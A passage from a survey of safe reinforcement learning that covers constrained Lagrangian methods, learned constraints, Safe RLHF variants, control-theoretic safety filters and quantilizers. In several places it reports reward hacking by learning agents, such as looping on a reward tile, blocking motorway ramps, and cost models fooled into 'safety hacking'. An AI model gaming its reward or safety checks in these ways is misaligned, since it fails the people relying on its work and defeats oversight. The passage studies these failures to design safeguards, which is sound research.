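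Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call this the cancellation of errors. The usual guarantees for Lagrangian methods permit it because they limit a sum in which a negative term can offset a positive one. It also makes choosing a final policy risky. If the engineers stopped training when λ was 0.035 and deployed the best policy for that value, the robot would take the fast route on every trip.

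The repair is to count only violations. Let C(π_k) be the expected cost of the policy used in episode k. The two ways of counting are:

with cancellation: the sum over k of C(π_k) − d

without cancellation: the sum over k of max(0, C(π_k) − d)

For the four trips above, the first sum is 0 and the second is 75. Müller and colleagues proved that a Lagrangian method can keep the second sum small. Their method adds a term that grows with the square of the violation. Under the ordinary Lagrangian, every mixture of the two routes gets the same score at λ = 0.04, so the score doesn't favor the right one. With the squared term, p = 0.25 is the single best answer, provided the learner can randomize.

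Müller and colleagues' bound on the total violation over K episodes grows in proportion to the square root of K, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors, which can be large, at most about 1,000 episodes in a million exceed the budget by one unit or more. The guarantee requires engineers to already have a policy that stays strictly under budget, know by how much, and run it for a while before the real learning starts. Their example is a policy that keeps a race car on the track, however slowly it drives. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions.

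Later methods reduce the violations further but have other drawbacks. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) has the learner aim below the budget by a margin that shrinks over time. The total violation hardly grows, but the bound on lost reward grows as T^(5/6), where T is the number of episodes. For a million episodes that is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for a square-root bound, again ignoring constants.

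Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present a learner that, with high probability, never exceeds its cost budget. It raises its cost estimates to allow for what it hasn't yet observed, so a policy that fits the budget on these estimates also fits it in reality. It needs a known safe policy to start from, and the bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the gap between that policy's cost and the budget.

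Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this kind of guarantee to continuous movement. Their method samples many models of how the robot might behave and accepts only policies that stay within the limit in every one. They tested it in simulation and on real robots. The guarantee assumes that the engineers know roughly how wrong their initial model can be and that at least one policy is safe under every model they consider possible.

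All of these methods judge a policy by its expected cost. The robot that randomly takes the fast route on a quarter of its trips has an expected cost of exactly 25 on every trip, so it never violates the limit in this sense, even though each fast trip costs 100. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) warns that the notions of safety in this literature are not interchangeable. Ruling out costly trips entirely would require both a per-episode limit and a method that prevents cancellation.

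### Learning a constraint from demonstrations

The repairs described so far assume the cost function is correct. Another approach, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, tries to learn it from examples of good behaviour. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the lower, shorter one. The simulator doesn't include the lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper one. The learner doesn't know about the lion, but it can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge because the reward alone doesn't explain the detour.

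The method assumes that the designers already have a simple reward for the main task, and it learns only what the agent should avoid. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current guess at the constraint.
2. Compare its behaviour with the expert's.
3. Adjust the guess to forbid what the policy does and the expert doesn't.

With a careful human courier as the expert, this loop teaches the delivery robot to avoid the school lane, even though there are no cameras there. With no constraint, the robot chooses the square, which the courier avoids, so the learner forbids it. The robot then chooses the lane, which the courier also avoids, so the learner forbids that too. The robot ends up taking the canal path, as the courier does. This partly answers the nearest unblocked strategy argument, because each substitute appears during training and the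 comparison with the expert rules it out before anyone deploys the robot.

Anwar and colleagues tested whether a learned constraint could also correct a faulty reward. Their agent was meant to circle a rectangular track clockwise, and it earned 3 points each time it stepped onto a tile marked with a dollar. When trained on the reward alone, it stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert, who completed proper laps. With a constraint learned from the expert's laps, it reached about the expert's level. A variant of a well-known imitation method did equally well, but a simple classifier trained to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart did much worse.

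They then applied constraints learned from one simulated robot, a four-legged "ant", to a different robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only their method reached expert-level performance. The two alternatives caused no violations, but their constraints forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than agents trained without any constraint. This supports the conjecture of Ray and colleagues that constraints carry over between tasks, though only for simple constraints on where a robot may go.

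The delivery example suggests a limit to such transfer. The demonstrations supply constraints where the old reward made harm profitable, but a new reward can make harm profitable elsewhere. If a fourth route, through a playground, earned 5 and caused many near misses, neither the courier nor the robot would take it, because the canal path earns 7. Comparing their behaviour would therefore give little reason to forbid the playground route. Anwar and colleagues' method also favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behaviour, which makes a speculative ban less likely. If the town later paid 15 for trips through the playground, the robot would go there, and its learned constraint would not stop it.

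Demonstrations of several tasks with different rewards would narrow this gap. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a multi-task version of the loop and turns the result into a function for safety filters. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need a great many demonstrations, and proposes active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples it will learn most from. It tests this on simulated vehicles, including a quadcopter, and on a real robot arm.

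A system that learns constraints from an expert's demonstrations must also decide how cautious to be about actions the expert never showed. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) look for a balance between staying close to the demonstrations and trying more rewarding steps that might be unsafe. They report good results against other recent algorithms on difficult benchmark tasks. A perfectly careful expert provides no examples of harm. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses how to learn from such data, a problem researchers were still working on in October 2026.

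### Learning a constraint from human feedback

Nobody can write down a cost function for everything harmful that a language model might say, so developers train one on people's judgments. The best-known method, Safe RLHF, appeared in 2023 as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, people compare pairs of responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons. Training then maximizes the reward model's score while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the cost model's average score under a threshold.

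Because the two judgments are separate, developers can collect new data on harm and retrain the cost model without changing the reward model, as Ray and colleagues had hoped. But the threshold here is harder to interpret than a limit on the number of unsafe steps. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the cost model learns from a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which only the difference between two costs matters. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the probabilities of all the comparisons unchanged. Developers therefore need additional information, such as labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe, to give a particular threshold meaning.

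The same source treats the limit on average cost as a relaxation of a limit on the outputs themselves, since the latter is harder to train with. It allows costs below zero, so a very harmless response can offset a harmful one. If 99 responses each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 99, the average is 0. A model that answers nearly all requests blandly could meet a threshold of zero and still occasionally produce a very harmful response.

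Several successors try to fix this or to reduce the amount of training, since Safe RLHF requires developers to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists some of them, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates a response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* returns to a fixed penalty.

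Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) deal with rare severe harm most directly in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They argue that an average cost can miss rare catastrophes. Their method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. The trained model should be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of cost. They also show how to give more weight to the worst outcomes, which provides control over a broad family of risk measures.

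In the two-route case, if the reference robot took the fast route on one trip in ten, the trained robot could take it no more often than that. The 99 bland responses would no longer make up for the terrible one unless the reference was at least as likely to produce something that bad. However, the guarantee is only as strong as the reference, so developers would have to know that the reference is acceptably safe. It also depends on the cost model's scores. A harmful response that the model scores as harmless satisfies the condition at every cost level, which leaves room for the "safety hacking" that Wachi and colleagues describe.

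## The case that a safety filter holds whatever the controller wants

Constrained learning makes a system safer by changing what it learns, so the result can only be as good as the cost function and the training. Control engineers prefer a safety argument that doesn't depend on the learning. They put a safety filter between the controller and the plant (the physical system being controlled). The filter checks every command before it reaches the motors and replaces any that could lead to disaster.

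For some plants, designers of safety filters can prove that the system will never enter a forbidden state under any controller. This includes a controller that is careless, broken, or rewarded for hitting a wall. The proof doesn't depend on what the controller is optimizing or how capable it is, so the designers don't need to know either.

Where the claim holds, it also counters the nearest unblocked strategy argument. In Yudkowsky's story, each penalty left another way to drug people. A filter forbids the harmful state itself, so it blocks every route there. A more capable controller may find many more routes, but its commands still have to go through the filter.

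### Forbidden states and safe states

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) show that many seemingly different methods rest on the same argument. It starts with a failure set, the states that the system must never enter. A system outside this set can already be unsafe, such as a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

Engineers therefore look for a smaller region that the system can stay in forever. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if the system never leaves the set once inside. A safe set contains no failure states, and at least one controller can make it forward invariant. Some safe sets are easy to find, since a parked robot in a static room can avoid collisions by never moving, but it is hard to find one large enough for the robot to do its job. The largest, called the maximal safe set, contains every state from which some controller could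 keep the system safe.

According to Hsu and colleagues, every safety filter combines a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that judges proposed actions, and a rule for changing the ones that fail. The guarantee then follows step by step:

1. The system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.
2. The controller proposes an action. The filter lets it through only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards, whatever disturbance occurs within the stated bounds.
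3. If the proposal fails this check, the filter substitutes an action that passes. There is always one available, because the fallback's own action passes.
4. The system is again in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, so the argument repeats.

The controller enters the argument only in step 2, and the conclusion is the same whatever it proposes. The filter has to keep the fallback available, but it may never need to use it.

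Unlike a budget on average cost, this guarantee applies to every moment of every run. Some filters offer a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, which allows a small chance of failure even when all the modelling assumptions are correct. Hsu and colleagues think this is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but warn that a statistical assessment can miss rare, extreme events in driving.

### The cart and the wall

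Suppose a cart moves along a track towards a wall at x = 10, with distances in metres. The controller sets the cart's speed u directly. Let h = 10 − x be the distance left to the wall. The cart is safe as long as h is zero or more.

Checking safety directly would mean considering every path the cart could take. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that a function like h replaces this check with a condition on each state separately. The mathematician Nagumo found the basic condition in the 1940s, which is that h must not be decreasing at the boundary of the set. For the cart, this means its speed towards the wall must be zero or less at x = 10.

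A filter that acted only at the wall would have to stop the cart dead. A filter that never let h decrease would stop the cart from approaching the wall at all. Control barrier functions fall between the two. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define them, they allow h to decrease, but only at a limited rate:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the permitted rate of approach shrinks to zero at the boundary. The simplest choice is α(h) = h. The cart's h changes at the rate −u, so the condition becomes −u ≥ −(10 − x), or:

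u ≤ 10 − x

The filter picks the permitted speed closest to the one the controller demanded. For the cart, this is the smaller of the demand and 10 − x. The table shows the cart starting at x = 0 with a controller that always demands 5 metres per second.

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Speed demanded (m/s) | Speed allowed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.16 | 5 | 1.84 |
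| 3 | 9.32 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 9.97 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 9.9998 | 5 | 0.0002 |

After the first second, the distance to the wall is 5e^(−(t−1)). It shrinks by about 63% every second but never reaches zero. If the controller commanded 500 metres per second, the distance would be 10e^(−t) from the start, and the cart still wouldn't reach the wall.

Ames and colleagues give a general theorem that if h is a control barrier function, any controller that satisfies the condition and varies smoothly enough with the state keeps the system in its safe set. They also report that, for bounded sets, if any controller can keep the system inside the set, then h satisfies the condition for some α. The condition is therefore no stricter than it has to be. When a plant's equations are linear in the command, a computer can find the closest permitted command at every control cycle by solving a small optimization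 problem.

The condition also helps when something pushes the system out. If a gust of wind puts the cart at x = 10.5, the rule requires a speed of −0.5 or less, so the cart backs up towards the wall's position. But if a steady wind adds 0.2 metres per second to whatever speed the filter allows, the cart creeps forward until 10 − x + 0.2 = 0, which puts it at x = 10.2. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves more generally that a system with disturbances stays in a relaxed version of the original set. An engineer who knows that the wind never exceeds 0.2 can subtract that amount from the permitted speed to restore the original guarantee.

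With this choice of α, the filter also has to update more than once a second. If it set the speed only once every 2 seconds, a cart 4 metres from the wall could move at 4 metres per second for the full 2 seconds and end up 4 metres past the wall.

### A game against the worst disturbance

The speed rule works because the cart can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that its brakes can slow it by at most 2 metres per second every second. At 9 metres from the wall, the rule allows a speed of 9 metres per second, but the cart would need 81 / 4 = 20.25 metres to stop. The safe set has to depend on speed as well as position, so h = 10 − x no longer describes it. Hsu and colleagues note that finding a valid control barrier function for a given plant is often difficult.

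Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a two-player game. The controller tries to keep the system out of the failure set, while the disturbance tries to push it in and can respond to the controller's choice at each instant. Real wind doesn't react to a cart's commands, but it could happen to be the worst possible wind for the command the controller chose. A guarantee against this opponent therefore covers every wind within the bounds.

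A small version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the cart's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per second, and its distance from the wall, the gap, is a whole number of metres. Each second, the controller can change the speed by one metre per second, and the cart then moves for a second at the new speed. The floor is slippery, so a moving cart may slide one extra metre. The disturbance determines whether it slides. The cart fails if it goes past the wall.

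The calculation works backwards from failure. At speed 2, the hardest braking still leaves the cart at speed 1, and with a slide it moves 2 metres, so gaps of 0 and 1 are lost. At speed 3, the cart may move 3 metres, so gaps of 0, 1 and 2 are lost. The next pass adds the states from which the disturbance can force the cart into one of these. At speed 3 with a gap of 3 or 4, the cart can end up at speed 2 with a gap of 0 or 1, so those states are lost too. Another pass adds no more states, so the calculation ends.

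| Speed (m/s) | Gaps lost in the first pass (m) | Gaps lost in the second pass (m) | Recoverable gaps (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0 or more |
| 1 | None | None | 0 or more |
| 2 | 0, 1 | None | 2 or more |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 or more |

The last column is the maximal safe set. Outside it, no controller could be sure of stopping in time, however well it drove.

The full method gives each state a number, not just a yes or no. Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, which for the cart is the gap. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that will occur from then on if both players play as well as they can:

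V(s) = min{ g(s), max over commands of min over disturbances of V(next state) }

The computer starts with V = g and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. At speed 3 with a gap of 4, the cart brakes to 2 and slides to a gap of 1, then brakes to 1 and slides to a gap of −1, so V = −1. With a gap of 5 it stops at the wall, so V = 0. The safe set contains the states where V is zero or more. When time and position are continuous, the formula becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type, which gives the method its name.

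The filter uses the same numbers. Suppose the cart is moving at 2 with a gap of 7, and the controller commands acceleration. In the worst case, that would leave a speed of 3 and a gap of 3, where V = −2, so the filter rejects the command. A switching filter then applies the safest command, which is to brake. An optimizing filter applies the permitted command closest to the controller's, which is to hold the speed at 2. In the worst case, this leaves a gap of 4, where V = 2. Wang and colleagues note that switching can make the motion erratic when a controller keeps driving the system to the boundary. Optimizing, as control barrier functions do, corrects the motion more smoothly.

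The main drawback is the size of the calculation. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10 billion points for five variables and a trillion for six. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car on a race track, which needs five variables even in a simplified model: two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate. For systems with many more variables, they recommend methods that train a neural network to approximate the safety function.

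The proof doesn't cover a learned approximation, however. Hsu and colleagues say that filters whose monitor is a neural network come with no guarantees, though they can work well in practice. They describe how to recover a guarantee by training a neural network as the fallback and treating it as untrusted. Before each action, the filter predicts all the states the fallback could lead to under the allowed disturbances, and approves the action only if the fallback avoids failure in every case.

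### Shields for systems with finitely many states

Some systems, such as a valve that is either open or closed, are easier to describe as a list of states than with equations of motion. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, apply the same kind of game to such systems. Designers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, next or eventually happen. They also write an abstraction, a simplified finite model that allows for everything the environment might do. A program then solves the game between the system and its environment and keeps only the actions that can't lead to a losing state.

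In one of their examples, a reinforcement learner controls the valve of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litres flow out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The game had 602 states, and the program built the shield in under a second. The shield doesn't allow the valve to open when the level is above 93, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve opened again. The program worked out both numbers from the safety rules and the abstraction.

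A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the learner's choice and overwrite it if it is unsafe. If it overwrites, the designers can either punish the learner for the unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the replacement action earned. With the second option, the learner may go on proposing unsafe actions forever, since each one is replaced by a safe action and earns that action's reward. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, on the condition that the shield stays on after training, because the learned policy may not be safe without it.

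They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far, that action could make a violation unavoidable. In experiments on grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari submarine game and the water tank, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

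### A simple controller behind a complicated one

Sophisticated controllers are often hard to verify, and simple ones are much easier. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s, takes advantage of this. The sophisticated controller runs the plant most of the time. A switching module monitors the state and hands control to a simple, verified controller before the plant leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Engineers then have to verify only the simple controller and the switch. For the cart with weak brakes, the simple controller could brake as hard as possible.

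Run-time assurance is a wider term for the same approach. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use it for systems that filter the output of an unverified primary controller, which may be a human operator. One example is the US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which monitors a fighter jet's flight path. In May 2016 it pulled an aircraft out of a dive after the pilot had lost consciousness. Its designers needed a theory of how the aircraft can recover, but not of what pilots are trying to do.

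The switching module has to determine where the recoverable region ends. It can compute the boundary in advance, as reachability analysis does, or check by simulation while the plant is running. In the second approach, which Hsu and colleagues call model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup. If the simulation ends safely, for instance with the robot at rest, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it uses the backup, which it checked from the current state in the previous cycle.

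Hsu and colleagues apply this to a robot exploring a building without a map. The robot treats space as free only after its sensors have confirmed it. The filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the known free space. If nothing in the building moves, exploration only adds to that space, so a stopping plan that was safe remains safe. The robot can then explore with any controller without hitting a wall it hasn't yet seen.

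### What filtering costs

In theory, a filter need not reduce performance more than safety requires. Hsu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which overrides only the actions that would take the system out of the maximal safe set, still allows the best safe behaviour. Designers can then write the filter without knowing the task, and train a controller on the filtered plant as if there were no safety constraint.

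They add that engineers can't compute a perfect filter for most practical robots. Real filters use smaller safe sets or more cautious rules, which do reduce performance. The cart with instant control could run at 5 metres per second to x = 9.9 in just under 2 seconds. Under the rule u ≤ 10 − x, it takes about 4.9 seconds, because it slows down for the last 5 metres. The rule u ≤ 10 × (10 − x) is just as safe in theory and cuts the time to about 2.1 seconds, but it relies more heavily on timing, because the filter has to update more than ten times a second.

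Assuming the worst about other people has a more visible drawback. Robots that allow for every possible human movement can end up unable to move at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues mention prototype self-driving cars that abandoned merges into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp. Designers can assume less hostile behaviour from people, but the robot is then usually no longer guaranteed to stay safe for all time.

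Filters can also make learning harder. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) describe two problems. A policy that ignores safety keeps pushing at the boundary, which makes the filter's interventions jittery. A filter that projects unsafe actions onto safe ones also needs extra computation and causes "action aliasing". At x = 9, for example, the filter reduces demands of 5, 50 and 500 metres per second to 1 metre per second, so the learner can't tell them apart by their results.

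Rao and colleagues instead learn safety and the task together. Their system estimates how safe the current policy is, in the same sense as V above, and uses that estimate as a ceiling on the value of task reward. Once a state's task value exceeds its safety value, more reward doesn't make the state more attractive. They prove that, once training has converged, the policy keeps the system in its safe set and earns as much reward as it can there. In simulated control tasks with neural networks, they report near-zero violations. Their method loses part of the filter's appeal, because safety again depends on how training went and covers only the resulting policy.

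Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the learned policy fixed and filters its actions. The method turns a cost budget into a limit on each action by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. With 25 units left and 100 steps to go, an action may have a cost of at most 0.25. The limit tightens in dense or changing traffic. Because each action can use only its share, the whole episode stays within budget.

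On four simulated driving tasks, the filter reduced the average collision rate by about 92%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. In the merging task under moderately changing traffic, the measured risk from close encounters fell sharply even though the minimum distance to other vehicles fell from 25.4 to 19.8, so the filter wasn't just keeping cars further apart. This is strong evidence that the filter helps, but collisions still happened, so it doesn't guarantee against crashes. The filter limits the estimated cost of each action, and Tomashevskiy assumes that an acceptable alternative always exists. A car that has come up too fast behind a stopped truck may not have one. The filters that Hsu and colleagues describe prevent this situation by blocking the action that would lead to it.

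Tomashevskiy also bounds the loss of reward from filtering. If the filter intervenes with probability at most η at each step, and each intervention changes the reward at that step by at most Δ, the total discounted return changes by at most ηΔ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With interventions on 5% of steps, a change of at most 1 each time and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5, compared with a highest possible return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound covers only the reward at the moment of each intervention, so a swerve that made the car miss its exit could reduce the return by more than the bound.

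Designers can reduce the loss by making the controller aware of the filter. Hsu and colleagues describe learners whose reward includes the safety value, so the filter intervenes less often, and planners that swerve gently in advance to avoid a sudden override. When a person is in control, the filter has to be gentler. *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents one for motor racing that changes the driver's actions as little as possible, without needing a model of what the driver intends.

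### What each guarantee assumes

All these proofs require the system to start inside the safe set and every command to pass through the filter, but their other assumptions differ.

| Method | Model of the plant | Disturbances covered | Measurement of the state | What designers must write down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier functions | Equations of motion, linear in the command for the fast version | None in the basic theorem; with disturbances, a relaxed set | Exact | A function h whose safe set contains no failure states |
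| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion, usually with six variables or fewer | Anything within known bounds | Exact | The failure set, usually as a distance from it |
| Shielding | A finite abstraction that allows for everything the environment can do | Any outcome in the abstraction | Correct labels for the current situation | Safety rules in temporal logic |
| Simplex and run-time simulation | A model that predicts how the backup will behave | None in the basic version; bounded ones in robust versions | Exact, or a conservative map of free space | The failure set, a backup controller, and a region where the backup can stay safely |

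The conditions listed under "exact" are hard to meet. Most of the theory assumes that the robot always knows its full state. Extensions allow for sensor noise and hidden objects, either by planning for every state consistent with the measurements or by using probabilities, but they are harder to compute and often more cautious. A wrong model is a more serious problem. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the system wins the game if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, so the construction does not require the shield to keep the system safe after that.

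Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee only establishes the conditions under which a particular system will avoid a particular class of failures. This is their reply to critics who sometimes object that engineers are promising absolute safety, which is impossible. They compare these conditions to the operational design domain of a self-driving car, the set of roads, weather and traffic in which its makers expect it to work. The theorems don't cover conditions outside that domain, even if the controller's own behaviour takes the system there.

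Someone also has to write the failure set. This is fairly easy for walls and water tanks and much harder for conversation, although *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes filters for AI dialogue. The delivery robot falls in between. If its failure set contained every state in which it comes too close to a pedestrian, and the robot could detect every pedestrian, the filter would protect children in the school lane as well as shoppers in the square. If the town instead wrote "too close to a pedestrian in the market square", the filter would allow every near miss in the lane, even though the proof would still be correct.

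## The case for limiting how hard the system optimizes

Constrained learning needs a cost function and a safety filter needs a failure set, so both require someone to describe the harm in advance. Some researchers doubt that any such description will be complete. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) raise the objection, which Ray and colleagues tried to answer, that constraints only move the design problem elsewhere. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) also do not assume that designers can specify every constraint that matters. These researchers would limit how hard the system optimizes, since a gap in a constraint does no harm if the system never reaches it.

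### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety theory group, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, for example those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability. If q is 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks towards 0, it comes closer to picking the best action the person might take. The quantilizer is a softer version of Yudkowsky's approved categories because it makes unusual strategies rare rather than forbidding them.

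Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative. Let D(a) be the action's probability under the trusted distribution, and let C be the average cost under that distribution. The top slice has a total probability of q, so the quantilizer scales up the probability of each action in it by 1/q and never picks the others. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, then:

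Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

average cost = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of D(a) × c(a) / q = C / q

For example, with C = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's average cost is at most 0.1. If a harmful action costs 1 and any other action costs 0, the trusted person does harm once in 1,000 actions and the quantilizer at most once in ten. The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions are in the top 1% and make up a tenth of it.

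Designers can use this bound without knowing the cost function, as long as they believe the trusted distribution has a low average cost. The bound still holds if the system becomes more capable, provided the trusted distribution stays the same, because it doesn't depend on how many strategies the system can find.

The delivery robot example shows how limiting optimization can help. Suppose human couriers take the canal path on 97% of trips, the school lane on 2% and the market square on 1%. The town has no cameras, and the robot ranks the routes only by return.

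| q | Square | Lane | Canal path | Average return | Average near misses | Bound, C/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 97% | 7.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 7.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 4 | 14 |

With q = 0.1, the robot still takes the safe route on most trips, although its instructions don't mention pedestrians. But it causes ten times as many near misses as the couriers and earns only 9% more. The tenfold increase equals the bound because both dangerous routes earn more than the safe one.

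Among strategies guaranteed to keep average cost at or below C/q, the quantilizer also has the highest expected utility. A strategy loses that guarantee if it makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, because that action might carry all the hidden cost. One answer in the discussion thread *explained simply quantilizers* describes this result as the important part of Taylor's work, since developers already use other ways of keeping a system close to a safe policy. It also suggests a simpler method that is almost as good: sample N actions from the trusted distribution and take the best. Best-of-N can choose an action only if it was among the N samples, so it makes no action more than N times as likely, and its average cost is at most N × C.

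### Where the bound is weak

The bound applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out a rare catastrophic action. If the trusted person would take such an action once in 100,000 choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might take it once in 1,000. Over 1,000 choices, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%, compared with about 1% for the person. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. It is also hard to check that C is low when most of it comes from a rare event, because a record of 10,000 of the person's actions would probably contain no catastrophe.

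The bound also requires that the cost never be negative. In the earlier example, where 99 responses cost −1 and one costs 99, C is 0, so the formula would put the average cost at 0 or less. But if the harmful response scored highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it every time, at a cost of 99. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyzes the case where the part of performance missing from the stated reward can be positive as well as negative. If it has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

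Carey also tested quantilizers on three video-game and simulation tasks with faulty rewards. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the reinforcement learner leaned forward until it fell over. Carey's quantilizers learned to imitate the human runs that scored highest on the faulty reward. They beat the reinforcement learners at the intended task in all three environments, but only the robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. A network trained on samples only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem, so it can lose some of the benefit.

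*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises a different worry about quantilizers, which are among the decision rules it analyses. Its version samples from a uniform distribution over outcomes, which is much less cautious than a distribution of human behaviour. But the analysis shows that the sampling rule alone does not make a quantilizer safe, and that its safety depends heavily on the distribution.

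### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models already limit optimization with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. To explain when such penalties work, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan first defined reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving.

They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, for example, a few autonomous cars can influence the flow of traffic. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but cars trained to raise it block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely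 while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy by comparing how often each one visits each situation and action. If the new policy visits each of its situation-action pairs five times as often as the base policy did, χ² is 5 − 1 = 4. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.6, the true gain is at least (1.6 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 0.5. If the policy moves further, to χ² = 25, and raises its proxy gain to 2.4, the lower bound falls to (2.4 − 0.6 × 5) / 0.8 = −0.75, so improvement is no longer guaranteed even though the measured reward is higher. A policy that does something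 the base policy never does has no guarantee. The same closeness to a reference distribution, called coverage, matters for learned safety models.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalize a policy for reaching different situations than the base policy, as well as for making different choices, because small changes in behaviour can add up over time. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy but pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They estimate the difference by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They prefer χ² to KL divergence because it rises much faster when a policy does things that the base policy rarely does.

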